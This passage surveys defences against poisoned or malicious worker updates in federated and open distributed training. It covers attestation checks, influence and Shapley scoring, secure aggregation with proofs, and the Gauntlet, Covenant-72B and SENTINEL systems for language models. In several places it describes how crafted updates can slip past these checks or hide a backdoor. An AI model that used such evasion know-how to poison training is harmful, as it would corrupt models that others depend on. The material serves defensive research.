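An earlier method asks whether a worker is training at all. Al Mallah, López and colleagues (2021), in *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*, called it attestedFL. A worker has to pass three checks on its own history:

- Its local model must approach the global model fast enough as training goes on.
- Its successive local models must become more similar in their output layers, as measured by the cosine.
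- Its error on a small validation set must not keep rising.

A worker can pass the third check even if its error stays the same. This protects an honest worker whose data barely appear in the validation set, because its training may not improve the results on that set.

The most realistic test used GPS data from ten people in Montréal to predict their mode of travel. One or two workers began attacking in round 30, 130 or 190. The cosine similarity between an honest worker's successive models stayed between 0.95 and 1, while an attacker's values were scattered between 0 and 1. Under attack, accuracy was on average 50% higher with all three checks than with no defence.

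Al Mallah and colleagues report accuracy but not detection rates or false alarms. In their MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, every worker had the same training data, so the tests could not show whether the checks reject unusual workers. They also describe the first check inconsistently. In the text, it rejects workers below a certain speed, but in the formula, it accepts only those workers.

The simulated attackers aimed at a different model in each round, which is the behaviour the checks detect. When the attackers pursued a fixed backdoor, the first check raised accuracy by only 1%, because their models made steady progress. The other two checks worked better. *PoisonedFL* later showed that untargeted attacks can also be steady.

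### Leaving a worker out of one round or all of them

Leave-one-out tests examine whether a worker helps or harms the model, which consistency with the past does not show. The 2020 rejection tests removed a worker from one round and kept the earlier rounds unchanged. A full leave-one-out test repeats the whole training without the worker, so the other workers receive different global models and send different updates.

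Xue, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning*, showed how the two are related. Let e(t) be the difference after round t between the actual global model and the model that would exist if worker i had never taken part. Let r(t) be the change that the worker's update makes in round t alone. Under plain averaging,

e(t) ≈ M(t)·e(t − 1) + r(t).

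The matrix M(t) describes how the other workers' training changes an existing difference between models. With one parameter and a loss of curvature h, each local step of size α multiplies the difference by 1 − αh, because models that differ by e have gradients that differ by h·e, and the step therefore changes the difference by −αh·e.

Suppose αh = 0.1 and workers take five local steps per round. Each round then multiplies an old difference by 0.9⁵ = 0.59. If a worker takes part only once and shifts the model by 1, the shift shrinks to 0.07 after five more rounds. If a worker instead shifts the model by 0.1 in every round, the total difference settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.59) = 0.24, more than twice the 0.1 that a one-round test measures.

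Neural networks also have regions where the loss curves downwards. With αh = −0.1, each round multiplies the difference by 1.61, so a shift of 1 grows to almost 11 after five rounds. An early update can therefore change the final model far more than it changed the model at the time.

One test measures an update's effect in the current round, which helps a server decide whether to use it. The other measures a worker's effect on the finished model, including effects that carried through rounds in which the worker was absent. An operator needs this second measure when an attack is discovered months later. If the server selects five of 100 workers per round, the other 95 have no one-round influence, although their earlier updates may still affect the model.

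### Estimating influence without retraining

An exact test for 100 workers requires training the model another 100 times. Xue and colleagues used the recursion for e(t) to estimate the result during normal training, with two changes to make it practical.

The first concerns errors that grow from round to round. In a test with a small network, the estimate for one layer reached about 10¹¹ after 200 rounds. Once the carried-over difference starts to grow in a layer, the server therefore keeps only r(t) for that layer from then on. This prevents the runaway growth but discards some of the long-term influence that the method should measure.

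The other change replaces the second derivatives, which require too much computation, with an approximation from the gradients on 50 randomly chosen examples per local step. The table compares the estimated effect on the loss with the effect in exact leave-one-out tests.

| Setting | Workers | Correlation with the exact test |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, non-identical data | 1,000 | 0.99 |
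| Network without activation functions, identical data | 50 | 0.80 |
| Convolutional network, non-identical data | 100 | 0.62 |

A correlation of 0.62 means the estimates account for only about 38% of the variation between workers (0.62² = 0.38). That may be enough to find groups of useful or harmful workers, but it is weak evidence for expelling a particular one. The hardest of the three settings is the closest to real use, but it still uses a small network for handwritten characters.

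Xue and colleagues then removed the workers with the lowest estimated value and continued training. Removing 30% of workers in the logistic regression setting raised accuracy from 53.9% to 55.7%, and removing 5% in the convolutional setting raised it from 76.1% to 76.5%. These experiments had no attackers, so they show that the estimate can identify less useful data but don't test whether it detects malicious updates.

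Each of the 50 gradients is as large as the model, so a worker that takes two local steps has to send 100 times as much data as usual, though Xue and colleagues describe the extra communication as slight. Gradients on single examples can also reveal more about private data than an averaged gradient does. The server also can't tell whether a malicious worker has sent its real gradients.

### The Memory Perturbation Equation

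Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, found a more general way to estimate a model's sensitivity to removed data. They describe the model by a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single value for each, and write λ for the numbers that specify this distribution. If λ_−M is the estimate without a set M of training examples, then

λ_−M − λ = ρ·(sum of g̃_j over all examples j in M).

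Here ρ is the step size, and g̃_j is the natural gradient of the loss on example j, which is the gradient rescaled to suit the distribution. Training subtracts these gradients, so adding them back takes a step in reverse without retraining.

For a simple average, λ is a total and a count. In the earlier example, ten workers sent numbers totaling −80, so the average was −8. Removing the malicious −89 leaves a total of 9 and a count of 9, so the average becomes 1.0. The equation is exact in simple cases like this and approximate for neural networks.

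For linear regression, the equation also shows which examples matter most. Removing an example changes the model's prediction for it by the prediction error times the prediction's variance without that example. In the same average, the error for −89 is −8 − (−89) = 81 and the variance is 1/9, so removing it raises the average by 9, the same result as the leave-one-out formula for plain averaging.

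Older estimates of this kind, called influence functions, assume that training has reached a point where the gradient is zero. The Memory Perturbation Equation also works during training, which matters for deep networks because their training often stops before that point.

Nickl and colleagues used the equation to understand models and to predict, from the training data alone, how well a model would do on new data. They did not design it to detect attacks. A high sensitivity means that the model depends heavily on an example, which could be mislabelled or the only case of a rare disease. To apply the equation to workers, a server would have to treat a worker's whole dataset as the set M and obtain the natural gradients without seeing the data. It would still need a separate measure of harm.

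### Influence scores with a memory

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation*, argue against influence functions in federated learning because the server could hardly verify the second derivatives that workers would have to supply. Their method, FedIF, uses only gradients and a public validation set. For a worker that received the global model w and returned w_i, the influence in one round is

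Φ_i = (w − w_i)·∇L(w) / ‖w − w_i‖,

where ∇L(w) is the gradient of the validation loss. A positive value means that a small step in the worker's direction would lower this loss.

Φ_i is the cosine of the angle between the worker's step and the server's preferred step, multiplied by a length that is the same for all workers. If FLTrust's server used the same data and took a single step, the two methods would therefore rank workers identically within a round. FedIF adds a memory. The server first rescales the values so that the lowest in the round becomes 0 and the highest 1. It then updates each participating worker's long-term score,

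new score = (1 − γ)·old score + γ·rescaled influence,

and weights the workers by these scores. Workers that did not take part keep their old scores.

The rescaling always gives the worker with the lowest influence a zero. If three honest workers have influences of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, they receive 1, 0.5 and 0. The memory reduces this effect when the order changes by chance from round to round. But a worker whose data differ slightly from the validation set may come last every time, and its weight will then shrink towards zero, however small the difference.

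A long memory also delays the response to an attack. With γ = 0.1, a worker with a score of 0.8 that starts to receive zeros still has a score of 0.38 after seven rounds.

Tang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, FedIF was about as robust as methods based on the Shapley value, or more so, and up to 450 times faster at aggregation. They tested it with wrong labels, noisy gradients and adversarial training samples, which are a milder test than updates crafted against a known aggregation rule.

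*Beyond Non-IID* uses scores to choose among honest workers. The server needs a model for its own task and has a small dataset representing that task. In one experiment, this dataset covers only some of the CIFAR-10 classes, and one group of workers has only the other classes. The server uses leave-one-out tests on its dataset to select the workers that help most, and repeats the tests during training because a worker's usefulness changes. This selection method led to faster training and higher accuracy than other methods.

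The method addresses mismatched data, not attacks. With this method, an honest worker can score low for one learner and high for another, so a low score is poor evidence of malice.

### Interactions between workers and the Shapley value

A leave-one-out test can miss effects that appear only when several workers are absent. The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, includes those cases. Imagine that the workers join one at a time, and let V(S) be the performance of the model built from a set S of workers. Worker i's Shapley value is the average of

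V(S with i) − V(S)

over every possible order of joining, where S is the set of workers that joined before i.

Suppose one worker is honest and two are malicious. The honest worker alone gives an accuracy of 0.90. Either malicious worker is enough to ruin the model, so every other group has an accuracy of 0.10, the same as the untrained model. Leaving any single worker out of the full group still gives an accuracy of 0.10, so all three have a leave-one-out impact of zero.

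The three workers can join in six orders. The honest worker raises accuracy by 0.80 in the two orders where it joins first, so its Shapley value is 1.6/6 = 0.27. Each malicious worker lowers accuracy by 0.80 only in the one order where the honest worker joins first and it joins second, so its value is −0.8/6 = −0.13. The Shapley value therefore separates the honest worker from the malicious ones, even though the malicious workers mask each other completely.

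The Shapley value also protects honest workers that duplicate one another. Suppose two hospitals both have cases of a rare disease, and either one is enough to raise accuracy from 0.85 to 0.90. Each has a leave-one-out impact of zero, because the other hospital can replace it. A server that removed both would lose five percentage points of accuracy. If the gain does not depend on the other workers, each hospital has a Shapley value of 0.025.

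The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs the performance of every possible group, which means 1,024 groups for ten workers and about 10³⁰ for 100. A server can instead sample random orders of workers. These include many small groups with few malicious workers, so masking is less of a problem than in tests on the full group. But Tang and colleagues consider even the approximations computationally demanding, because the server has to build and evaluate many models in every round.

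Like any score based on a validation set, the Shapley value gives the two hospitals no credit for the rare disease if the set contains no cases of it.

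## Checking updates that the server cannot see, 2021–2026

A server has to see each worker's update to compute trust scores, influence scores or Shapley values, but an update can reveal the worker's training data. Suppose a hospital trains a linear model on one patient with measurements (0.6, 1.5), and the model's prediction is 1.0 too low. With squared error, the gradient for the weights is twice the error times the measurements, or (−1.2, −3.0), and the gradient for the constant term is −2.0. Anyone who sees these numbers can recover the measurements exactly by dividing the first two by the third.

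Averaging over many patients makes it harder to reconstruct training data from updates, but *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that do so on a large scale. Many systems therefore use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

In one form of secure aggregation, each pair of workers agrees on a secret random number. One worker adds the number to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. In this example, A and B share the number 7, A and C share −4, and B and C share 12.

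| Worker | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +7 − 4 | 4.0 |
| B | 1.2 | −7 + 12 | 6.2 |
| C | 0.5 | +4 − 12 | −7.5 |
| Sum | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |

The server learns that the updates add up to 2.7, so their average is 0.9. Real protocols use very large random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so a masked value on its own carries no information about the update.

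If C is malicious and its update is −50, it sends −58 and the sum is −47.8. The server can detect that something is wrong, but it can't identify the worker responsible, because the three masked values fit any three updates that add up to −47.8. *CQSA* (2026) notes this limit on detecting Byzantine workers.

Krum needs the distances between updates, the median needs each worker's value for every parameter, and a leave-one-out test needs the sum without a given worker's update. The server has none of these, but it can still compute a plain average, which a single malicious worker can control.

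### What the server must learn to blame a worker

To attribute a bad update to a particular worker, the server needs at least one piece of information that depends on that worker's update and is linked to the worker's identity. A single "passed" or "failed" is enough, but some party has to compute it from the hidden update, and there must be grounds for trusting the result.

A leave-one-out comparison of the models themselves reveals far more than that. In the example with honest workers, the average is 0.9 with C and 1.1 without it, so C's update must be 0.9 + 2 × (0.9 − 1.1) = 0.5. For m workers, rearranging the earlier leave-one-out formula for plain averaging gives

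w_i = w + (m − 1)·(w − w_−i).

A server that sees both models therefore knows the worker's whole update. The change in loss is only one number, but computing it requires both models.

### Proofs about hidden updates

A *zero-knowledge proof* allows someone to prove a statement about secret numbers without revealing them. *zPROBE* (2022) combines such proofs with secure aggregation:

1. The server divides the workers into random clusters and learns only the average update of each cluster.
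2. It uses the median of these averages to set a test for individual updates.
3. Zero-knowledge proofs show whether each hidden update passes, and the server removes those that fail.

The server learns the cluster averages and whether each worker passed. It needs no trusted data, but most clusters should be free of malicious workers. Larger clusters hide each worker's update better, but they are more likely to include a malicious worker, which makes the median less reliable. With 10 malicious workers among 100, about 58% of random clusters of five contain none, compared with 33% of clusters of ten.

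*zPROBE* also considers using the median of the cluster averages as the new model, which resembles bucketing. Testing each update instead lets the server keep updates from honest workers that shared a cluster with a malicious one. According to *zPROBE*, the overhead grows more slowly than the number of workers. A test based on the range of normal updates may still accept the small shifts that Baruch and colleagues used.

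### Testing updates on other workers' private data

SLVR, a method by Choi and colleagues, uses the workers' own data to check whether an update improves the model. It relies on *secure multi-party computation*, in which several computers calculate a result from data that none of them can see. Each worker splits its numbers into random shares that add up to the original, for example 5 into 12, −20 and 13, and sends different shares to different computers.

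With m workers, f of them malicious, one round works as follows:

1. Each worker shares its update and a few of its training examples with a committee of computers.
2. For each update, the committee picks 2f + 1 workers at random and uses their examples to measure how much the update raises accuracy over the previous global model.
3. It takes a trimmed mean of these results as the update's score.
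4. It keeps the m − f updates with the highest scores, provided they are not much longer than the median update, and reveals only their aggregate.

More than half of the committee must be honest, or its members could combine their shares and read the updates. Some workers may also supply false test data. With 100 workers and f = 10, the committee picks 21 workers at random to test each update and discards the five highest and five lowest results. More than five malicious workers in that group could distort the score, but this happens in only about 0.5% of draws.

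In the strongest attack that Choi and colleagues considered, malicious testers gave every malicious update the highest possible score and every honest one the lowest. The attackers also designed their updates to defeat the check in use. The table shows accuracy in percent after 500 rounds with 10% malicious workers.

| Check | MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit based on the median length | 88.3 | 19.8 | 21.8 |
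| Length limit based on public data | 45.4 | 18.9 | 12.2 |
| Distance from an update trained on public data | 96.5 | 30.8 | 29.1 |
| Angle to the previous global update | 86.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| SLVR | 97.4 | 83.6 | 73.3 |

Under simpler attacks, every method reached 77 to 80% on CIFAR-10, so tests with only those attacks would have shown no advantage for SLVR.

SLVR also adapts when the workers' data change. When some workers switched from MNIST to images of house numbers, both checks based on an update trained on public MNIST data rejected every update from those workers. SLVR accepted some of them, and the model improved on both kinds of images. But Choi and colleagues switched off SLVR's length limit for this test, so they didn't show that one configuration can both adapt and resist attacks.

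The main drawback is computing time. With 20 workers, ten test images per worker and the image network ResNet-18, the accuracy check took 58 minutes per round on a simulated wide-area network. At that rate, 500 rounds would take about 20 days. One laptop simulated all three committee members, so better hardware and parallel computation would make the check faster. The 58-minute figure applies only if committee members follow the protocol.

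SLVR never reveals which updates failed its checks. This protects workers' privacy, but if a hospital's software sent harmful updates in every round, neither the hospital nor whoever runs the server would find out.

### Identifying workers from group sums

Laboratories can find infected people by testing pooled samples. *FedGT* (2023) applies the same idea to overlapping groups of workers. The server learns the sum of each group's updates, tests the resulting models and works out which workers are probably malicious.

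*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) illustrates this with five workers in three groups: {1, 3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5}. If only worker 3 is malicious, only the first group does badly, and if only worker 5 is malicious, the second and third groups do. Each worker produces a different pattern, so the server can identify a single malicious worker. But if workers 1 and 2 are both malicious, all three groups do badly, just as they would if only worker 4 were.

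The server cannot recover any single update from the three sums, even by combining them. But if it also learns the sum over all five workers, it can add the first two group sums and subtract the total to get worker 4's update. The choice of groups therefore has to account for everything else the server learns. Larger groups hide workers better, and a single group of all workers gives full secure aggregation but no way to identify a malicious worker.

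Xhemrishi and colleagues combined these groups with a method called Quality Inference. It compares the improvement from two groups, gives a point to each member of the better group and takes one from each member of the other. Members also lose a point if their group doesn't improve the model. The server adds up the points over many rounds.

The table compares detection with 15 workers. The F1 score combines the share of flagged workers that are malicious with the share of malicious workers that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The method in the last column compares angles and requires access to individual updates.

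| Data | Malicious workers | Quality Inference with groups | FedGT over many rounds | Angles between visible updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, identical | 5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, non-identical | 1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, non-identical | 5 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Skin lesions, non-identical | 1 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Skin lesions, non-identical | 5 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

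Detection worked in this experiment even though the updates were hidden, but the malicious workers only trained on wrong labels. The experiment did not test updates designed to evade the group comparisons.

Repeated tests also weaken privacy. FedGT improved over many rounds only when the groups changed between rounds. But late in training, a worker's model hardly changes from one round to the next, so a server could combine sums from different groupings almost as if they came from the same round. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave this problem open.

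### Proving that the server followed its own rule

A dishonest server could drop a competitor's update and claim that it failed a test. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which workers and outside auditors can check the server without seeing other workers' updates. The server itself sees all of them, so the system does not provide secure aggregation.

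Each worker rescales its update to a fixed length and sends it to the server along with the original length. It also publishes *commitments*, which hide these numbers but prevent anyone from changing them later. The server checks that the rescaled updates have the right length, adds them up and computes the cosine of the angle between each one and the sum. It accepts the updates whose cosine is above a threshold and averages them at their original lengths. It then publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it did this correctly with every submitted update. The proofs do not show which workers it rejected, or even how many, because attackers could use that information to adjust their updates.

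Across six attacks and three datasets, accuracy averaged 2.7 points below that of plain averaging without an attack. The drop was 2.8 points for the median, 4.1 for Krum and 1.8 for FLAegis, an earlier method by the same group that is impractical to verify. The proofs took minutes and hundreds of megabytes at the tested sizes, and most of this overhead grows with the number of parameters times the number of workers.

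The proofs show only that the server applied its rule correctly, not that the rule is good. For example, the core rule does not limit the length of accepted updates, so a very long update with an acceptable angle could dominate the average.

### Leave-one-out scores that workers report about themselves

In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) look for scores that work with full secure aggregation, without smaller groups or a committee. They consider a consortium in which every organisation takes part in every round and trains honestly, but may lie afterwards to get a larger share of a reward.

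Let w_old be the global model at the start of the round, and let worker i's contribution be U_i = (w_i − w_old)/m. The new global model w is w_old plus the sum of all contributions. Let V be a model's performance on a shared test set. The leave-one-out score is

V(w) − V(w − U_i),

where w − U_i is the average that would result if worker i had returned the old model unchanged. A positive score means the worker helped.

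Under secure aggregation, only worker i knows U_i, so only worker i can compute this score. The worker then reports the score to the server, which can't check it. The server also has to give the test set to all the workers, so a dishonest worker could train on it.

Even honest leave-one-out scores, unlike Shapley values, ignore smaller groups of workers and don't generally add up to the total value the consortium wants to divide.

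### Fair-Private and Everybody-Else

Worker i can compute the performance of four models: w_old, w, w_old + U_i and w − U_i. The first new score, Fair-Private, uses all four. It averages the loss from leaving the worker out and the gain from adding it to the old model:

a_i = ½·([V(w) − V(w − U_i)] + [V(w_old + U_i) − V(w_old)]).

Each worker's score is a_i divided by the sum of all a_i, times V(w). Leave-one-out tests miss the value of hospitals with duplicate data, but adding a worker to the old model can reveal it.

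Fair-Private still has each worker evaluate itself, although Jaramillo Velez and colleagues proved that the scores add up to V(w), that equally useful workers get equal scores, and that a worker contributing nothing gets zero.

The second score, Everybody-Else, uses reports from the other workers. Worker j reports how much value comes from everyone except itself:

r_j = [V(w) − V(w_old + U_j)] + [V(w − U_j) − V(w_old)].

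Worker i's unscaled score is the sum of all these reports except its own. The other workers cannot isolate i's contribution, but i belongs to every group they evaluate. The server then rescales the scores so they add up to V(w).

In an example from the paper, worker A contributes nothing, B contributes 1 and C contributes 2, whatever group they join. The old model has a value of 0 and the new one a value of 3. The last column shows what happens if A falsely reports 0.

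| Worker | Fair-Private | Honest report r | Everybody-Else | Everybody-Else if A lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Everybody-Else gives A a positive score even though A contributed nothing. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept this in return for resistance to manipulation, and prove that no worker's unscaled score depends on that worker's own report.

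But the report does enter the total used for rescaling. By reporting 0, A lowers the scores of B and C, doubles its own and moves from last place to first. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that workers can lower one another's scores and suggest replacing the sum with a median or looking for unusual reports. Their theorem therefore rules out only direct manipulation. In a test with six workers, a single report accounted for up to 31% of another worker's score.

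Everybody-Else also makes the scores much more equal. If nine workers' values a_i add up to the total improvement, a worker that contributed nothing still gets 7/64, or 10.9%, of the total, close to the average share of 11.1%. The ranking may help find poor contributors, but the scores would be a bad basis for dividing money.

### How well the new scores match the Shapley value

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared the scores with Shapley values computed by retraining a model for every possible group drawn from nine workers. The table shows the rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the workers in the same order.

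| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Brain scans | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tissue images | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The two new scores perform almost identically because they contain the same information. The definitions give r_i = 2·[V(w) − V(w_old)] − 2·a_i, so a worker with a higher a_i has a lower r_i and a higher Everybody-Else score. If all reports are honest and the totals are positive, both scores rank the workers in the same order.

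Both need little computation. With two models per worker plus the old and new global models, nine workers need 20 evaluations, while the Shapley value requires evaluating 512 groups of workers. Accuracy declines as the consortium grows, but more slowly than for leave-one-out. With 15 workers on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation with an approximate Shapley value was 0.86 for Everybody-Else and 0.43 for leave-one-out.

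In a detection test, one of nine workers trained on swapped labels. Both new scores ranked it last more often than leave-one-out did, and almost as often as the approximate Shapley value. This supports using them to find bad data or faulty software when workers report honestly. The threat model excludes malicious training and collusion, so the test provides little evidence about a worker that alters its update and then lies about the scores.

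## Scoring contributors in open training of language models, 2025–2026

Some projects now train language models over the internet with unvetted workers, each training on part of a public collection of web text. Because the text is public, it doesn't need secure aggregation, which protects private training data, so the server can inspect every update.

Rounds of open training work as they do in federated learning, except that the server has as much trusted data as it needs, so it can test any update. It can also assign text to workers at random, which makes an unusual update less likely to come from an honest worker with unusual data.

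If a project pays its workers, some who have no wish to damage the model may still copy another worker's update or submit one update under several names.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that these projects' training runs are about 1,000 times smaller than those of leading models but are growing faster, according to *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*, an article on the German cryptocurrency news site BTC-ECHO.

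### Gauntlet

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring system called Gauntlet, which runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency. A participant called a validator does most of the server's work by scoring the updates and announcing which ones to use. The workers then download those updates and each compute the same new global model.

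In each round, the validator does the following:

1. **Fast checks.** It checks whether each of a large group of workers sent an update on time and in the right format. Workers also send a few of their model's parameters, from which the validator estimates how many steps their copy has drifted from its own. It tolerates a drift of up to three steps.
2. **Loss test.** It picks a few workers at random. For each one, it measures the loss on a random sample of text before and after applying that worker's update to the current model.
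3. **Assigned data.** It repeats the loss test on the text it assigned to that worker. An honest update should help more on this text than on the random sample.
4. **Rating.** It ranks the tested workers by their improvement on the random text and updates their long-term ratings with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in multiplayer games.
5. **Selection and payment.** It multiplies each worker's rating by its record from step 3, and selects the workers with the highest scores. It pays workers in proportion to the square of the amount by which their score exceeds the lowest one.

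The record in step 3 is a running average of test results, scored +1 when the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 when it didn't. A worker that passes 80% of these tests ends up near 0.6. A worker that copies someone else's update should pass only about half of them, which gives a record near zero and therefore almost no score. Each failed fast check multiplies the record by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to 24% of its value.

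The rating is needed because the raw improvements vary greatly from round to round, even for a worker that always does the same thing. Squaring the scores discourages participants from splitting their hardware among several identities. A worker that scores 2 above the lowest earns four shares, while two workers that each score 1 above it earn only two in total.

The loss test computes

L(w) − L(w − β·Δ_i),

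where w is the current model, Δ_i is worker i's update, written like a gradient so that the server subtracts it, and β is the strength at which the validator applies it. Lidin and colleagues set β below the learning rate used for the real training step, because a single update is noisier than an average of many. Suppose the loss is (w − 1)², the model is at 0, and an update would move it to 3 at full strength. The loss would rise from 1 to 4, a score of −3. At a quarter of the strength, the update moves the model to 0.75 and scores +0.94.

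### Adding one update or leaving one out

Gauntlet's loss test closely resembles Zeno's score from 2018, without the penalty for long updates. Both add one update to the current model, while a leave-one-out test removes one update from the aggregate. Under plain averaging with small steps, add-one and leave-one-out tests rank workers almost identically. However, an add-one test gives every useful update a positive score because it compares the update with no update at all. A leave-one-out test in effect compares it with the average update, so some workers look harmful even when all are honest.

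The rankings can differ when updates overlap. Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, both currently 0, and the loss is (x − 1)² + (y − 1)². Workers A and B have learned the same thing, and C has learned something else. The server averages their changes. The add-one test applies each change at a third of its strength, its share of the average. A positive score means the worker helped.

| Worker | Change to (x, y) | Add-one score | Leave-one-out score |
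|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 | −0.125 |
| B | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 | −0.125 |
| C | (0, 1.5) | 0.75 | 1.0 |

The add-one test gives all three workers the same score. It can't show that C's contribution is unique or that A might have copied B, so Gauntlet needs the separate test on assigned data. The leave-one-out test detects the overlap, but it penalises the honest worker as much as the copier.

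Add-one tests are better at exposing identical malicious updates, which can mask one another in a leave-one-out test. They also suit a validator with limited time, because it can test a few workers without rebuilding the aggregate. But they don't measure how updates combine. Several updates that each lower the loss may overshoot when applied together if the real training step is larger than the one the validator tested.

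### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could register. The validators tested five workers per round, and the system combined the updates of the 15 highest-scoring workers. The paper does not report how many workers took part in total or how many updates failed the checks.

The model performed about as well as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible endings for short texts. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, the model scored 71.4% and the conventional one 71.9%. The comparison is approximate because the workers controlled how much text they processed. Lidin and colleagues estimate the total at 100 to 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 120 billion for the conventional model.

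Because the system tests only five workers per round, a worker can go several rounds untested. If 25 workers had been active, each would have faced the loss test once every five rounds on average, with an 11% chance of going ten rounds without one. The system therefore also limits the effect of an untested update. It rescales all the selected updates to the same length before averaging them, then keeps only the sign of each parameter's average. Every parameter moves by the same small amount, so no update can cause a large jump. But if the honest updates nearly cancel out for some parameter, a single malicious one can still determine which way it moves.

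Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious worker might escape the scoring, or do damage with one bad update before its rating falls. They report that rescaling greatly reduced the influence of Byzantine workers in practice, but give no figures. Their controlled simulations included no attackers. They compared an ordinary worker with one that processed twice as much text and one whose model had fallen three rounds behind, and the ratings separated all three.

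### The 72-billion-parameter Covenant run

The same group, now called Covenant AI, launched a much larger run in September 2025. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting 72-billion-parameter model, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each worker needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, so fake workers cost far more than fake phones, at least if they have to train well enough to be selected.

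At least 70 different workers contributed to the model over the run. On average, 24.4 workers submitted an update in each round, and the system used 16.9 of them, with a limit of 20 per round. It left out about 7.5 updates per round, or 31%. Lidin and colleagues say that updates could be left out because they failed the validation checks, were of low quality or looked like copies, but they don't report how many fell into each group. The system may have left out some good updates only because of the limit.

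At the standard batch size, training on 1.1 trillion tokens takes about 5,500 rounds, so the system left out roughly 40,000 updates. Analyzing these updates could show whether anyone attacked the run and whether Gauntlet detected it. The rejection rate alone is weak evidence on both questions.

With about 17 updates in each round's average, one malicious worker controls 6% of the updates and three control 18%. These shares are much higher than is realistic in a network of a billion phones. The run resembles a small consortium, except that the workers are anonymous and have signed no contracts.

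The system rescaled updates using their median length to limit each worker's influence. A coordinate-wise median would have been hard to apply because workers sent only 64 of every 4,096 values (1.6%) to save bandwidth. Unless most workers chose the same parameters, the median for almost every parameter would have been zero.

The finished model was comparable to older models trained in data centres. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while LLaMA-2-70B, Meta's 2023 model, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag it scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. The models trained on different data, so these scores do not isolate the effect of open participation. They show that a large run with unvetted workers can finish without collapsing, but they cannot rule out a backdoor.

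The people who built and operated the system wrote both reports. Outsiders can test the published models, but the claims about participation and filtering rest largely on the operators' own account. Covenant AI's progress report, *Checkpoint-One*, also describes faults during the run. The validator sometimes ran out of memory, which could cause workers to lose synchronisation. The operators changed the reward rules to reduce such problems, so the results come from more than one version of Gauntlet.

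The system also depended heavily on one validator. Several could influence the payments, but the one with the most currency at stake supplied the list of selected workers and the saved models that anyone joining late needed. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor and accused one of the network's founders of holding far more control than the network's public image suggested. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reported the accusations and noted that nobody had independently confirmed them.

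### SENTINEL: checking signals between layers

Gauntlet works only if every worker can hold and train the whole model. With *pipeline parallelism*, each worker holds only some of the layers. It receives intermediate results, called activations, from the worker before it, computes its own layers and passes the result on. Gradients then travel in the opposite direction. No worker produces an update to the whole model, so the server can't score workers by adding or removing such updates. A false activation also corrupts the work of every later layer, which can make honest workers look malicious.

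Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted computers called verifiers between the layers. Several workers hold copies of the same layers and process different text. For each group, the verifier keeps a running average of the activations,

m(t) = 0.9·m(t − 1) + 0.1·(average activation in step t),

and a similar one for the gradients, with a weight of 0.8 on the past. It then compares each worker's signals with these averages in four ways, such as the average size of the difference and the share of values with the opposite sign.

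The verifier uses recent honest signals to estimate how large a difference is normal. If the middle half of the recent distances lies between 0.8 and 1.2, with a median of 1.0, it initially flags distances at least 0.6 from the median, which is 1.5 times the range's width of 0.4. It then adjusts the factor of 1.5 to keep false alarms rare. A worker is banned after five violations but can clear a violation with 100 normal steps. When the verifier detects a false activation, it alerts the verifiers of later layers so that they don't attribute the error to the workers there.

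Although it is called decentralised, this method requires the verifiers and the workers that hold the first and last layers to be honest. Training must also begin with only honest workers so that the averages start out reliable.

### How SENTINEL performed under attack

Unlike the Gauntlet studies, this one tested deliberate attacks. In the main experiment, 128 workers trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A quarter of the workers in each attacked group were malicious, but only a quarter of the malicious workers attacked at the same time. The table shows some of the results. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

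| False signal | Attack | Malicious workers caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | All zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations | Values from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations | Noise that imitates normal values | 100% | 3.83 | 7.68 |
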